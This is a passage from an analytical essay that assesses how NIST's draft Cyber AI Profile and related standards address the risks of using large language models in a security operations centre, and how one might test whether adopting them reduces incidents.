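Megas and colleagues recommend training analysts to recognise hallucination (PR.AT-01) and using human checks to protect automated defences from it (GV.OC-05). But for RS.AN-06, on keeping records of an investigation, they recommend only standard practice under both Secure and Defend, so the profile leaves the CSF's gap around invented findings open. The omission is significant because the profile lists writing incident reports and summaries among the ways AI can help a security team.

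Human review is the draft's usual safeguard, including for analysing events (DE.AE-02) and validating incident reports (RS.MA-02), but reviewers vary widely in how many errors they catch. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved between 24 and 55 percent of unsafe requests, depending on what the approval screen showed. Megas and colleagues include overreliance among the risks to assess under ID.RA-04, but don't suggest how to measure it. Their advice on estimating an incident's scope (DE.AE-04) is more concrete: compare the AI's estimate with "ground truth data", which for a list of affected mailboxes could be the mail server's own log.

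Bias appears in three places, none of them under Detect or Respond:

- ID.IM-01 advises organisations to consider biases in the data they use to evaluate a model.
- PR.AT-01 includes bias among the faults that analysts should learn to spot.
- PR.PS-06 lists "bias towards certain inputs" as a consideration in software development, along with repeatability.

PR.PS-06 comes closest to addressing unequal verdicts. A development team could meet it with a counterfactual pair test, but the entry doesn't mention one. An analyst trained under PR.AT-01 would struggle to notice the problem from individual alerts, because each verdict may look reasonable until someone compares it with a similar case.

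Latency appears only under PR.IR-04, on having enough capacity. Megas and colleagues recommend dedicated computing for critical applications that need quick responses, and reserving capacity for AI defences during incidents. This would help with the earlier burst of 30,000 alerts, which overwhelmed 30 LLM workers. Processing the burst within the hour would take

$$\frac{30{,}000 \times 15}{3{,}600} = 125$$

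workers, or 95 more than the SOC normally runs. Few companies would pay to keep that many ready. The profile gives no maximum waiting time, so a company could follow the advice by reserving five extra workers and still be hours late.

The table summarises what the draft offers on the five main risks. All of it is voluntary advice, but an auditor could check whether a company had followed some of it.

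| Risk | Main advice | What an auditor could check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading content | Train analysts; have people review AI output | Training and review records | A check of investigation records against the logs |
| Latency | Reserve computing capacity | Whether the capacity exists | A maximum waiting time |
| Bias | Examine evaluation data; train analysts | Whether someone examined the data | A comparison of similar cases |
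| Misclassification | Measure precision, recall and overrides | Whether the figures exist | An acceptable miss rate |
| Incidents caused by an LLM | Separate identities; AI-specific response procedures | A drill from detection to recovery | Criteria for declaring the incident |

### From advice to controls

NIST has a separate project to turn such advice into detailed controls through overlays, which adapt its general control catalogue, SP 800-53, to particular uses. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as fully specified sets of controls with additional guidance.

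An overlay for LLMs could, for example, make the advice on misclassification testable. It could require a SOC to replay a set of known attacks every month, record how many of the resulting alerts the model closes, and withdraw the model's permission to close alerts if the miss rate exceeds a limit written down in advance. An auditor could then check the test set, the results and whether the SOC acted on them. Each organisation might still choose its own limit.

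NIST's control overlay project is at an early stage. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026) lists five proposed uses: LLM assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. The project page, updated in October 2026, lists no draft overlay for LLM assistants or agents, the uses most relevant to a SOC.

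Even the finished overlays may not cover all five risks. They focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Delayed verdicts could fall under availability and a false entry in an incident file under integrity, but unequal treatment of employees fits none of the three well.

Other organisations have produced documents that a company can use in the meantime. An annex to ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 AI management standard, includes controls on verification and validation, monitoring, event logs and communicating incidents. A company could use the verification control to set a maximum miss rate or require a bias test. But as with ISO 27001, a certificate alone wouldn't show that the company had done either.

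EN 304 223 is a December 2025 security standard for AI models and systems from ETSI, a European standards body. It grew out of a British code of practice and contains 13 principles, including testing, human responsibility and monitoring a system's behaviour. It is more specific than the CSF about attacks on AI, but it mainly covers the security of the AI system rather than slow or inconsistent verdicts from a well-protected model.

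The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, released in July 2025, is a much longer catalogue, with 243 control objectives in 18 areas, but someone still has to turn the relevant objectives into tests with pass marks. ISO/IEC 27090, which circulated as a draft in 2025, offers guidance on security threats to AI systems. It can help a team choose its controls but doesn't set requirements for certification.

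A SOC could reasonably use the Cyber AI Profile to find where its existing plan needs changes and one of the control catalogues to write those changes down. It would still have to set its own limits for missed attacks and waiting times.

### What the January 2026 workshop asked for

NIST discussed the preliminary profile with government, industry and academia on 14 January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the main themes. Participants raised governance problems, the need for consistent terms, and the ways attackers can reach an AI system. They also discussed opportunities to use AI in defence, and suggested more specific, risk-based guidance with resources such as worked use cases.

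Consistent terms would help with the new incident categories. If one company records a leaked price list as "prompt injection", another as "data leak" and a third as "AI malfunction", nobody can combine their records to find out how common such leaks are. A shared list of terms would also help a provider recognise when several customers have reported the same problem.

The request for specific guidance conflicts somewhat with another theme, keeping the profile stable over time. A detailed procedure for today's mail assistants could be out of date within a year, while advice general enough to last may leave a SOC to work out the procedure itself. NIST could keep the outcomes stable and put the details in use cases that it updates more often. The planned overlays already separate outcomes from details in a similar way.

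NIST followed the workshop with three online working sessions in April and May, including one on clarifying the approach and wording of the profile's elements, such as the priorities and considerations (NIST, 2026). Changes to these elements could alter the count of 21, 5 and 20 considerably. A new sentence under DE.AE-08 would reclassify only one outcome, but it could determine whether a SOC recognises an incident caused by its own agent.

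### Would adopters have fewer incidents?

NIST hasn't finished the Cyber AI Profile or the LLM overlay, so it is too early to measure the effect of the final versions. Organisations can already use the draft profile, and NIST notes that federal agencies may apply its concepts before the final version. But a count of users would be hard to interpret, because one company might take a few ideas from the draft while another works through all 106 outcomes. For the published standards, counting certificates would measure how many organisations had passed an audit, but not whether their LLMs caused less harm.

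Testing whether a standard reduces incidents would require a large study. Suppose 4 percent of companies have a serious LLM incident each year, and adopting a standard halves that rate. Researchers would need about 1,140 companies that had adopted the standard and as many that hadn't to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

Even then, the comparison could be misleading. Companies that adopt a standard early may already be more careful than others, which would make the standard look better than it is. They may also notice more of their incidents, which would make it look worse. For example, a company might have blamed employees for leaks caused by an LLM until it gave its agents separate identities.

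Drills would provide evidence sooner. Researchers could plant the same harmless test incident in 30 companies before and after they adopted a set of controls, and measure how many detected it and how long they took to contain it. For triage, they could replay the same attacks and compare the miss rates. This would test whether the new controls improve a company's response to incidents, though it wouldn't show how often real incidents occur.
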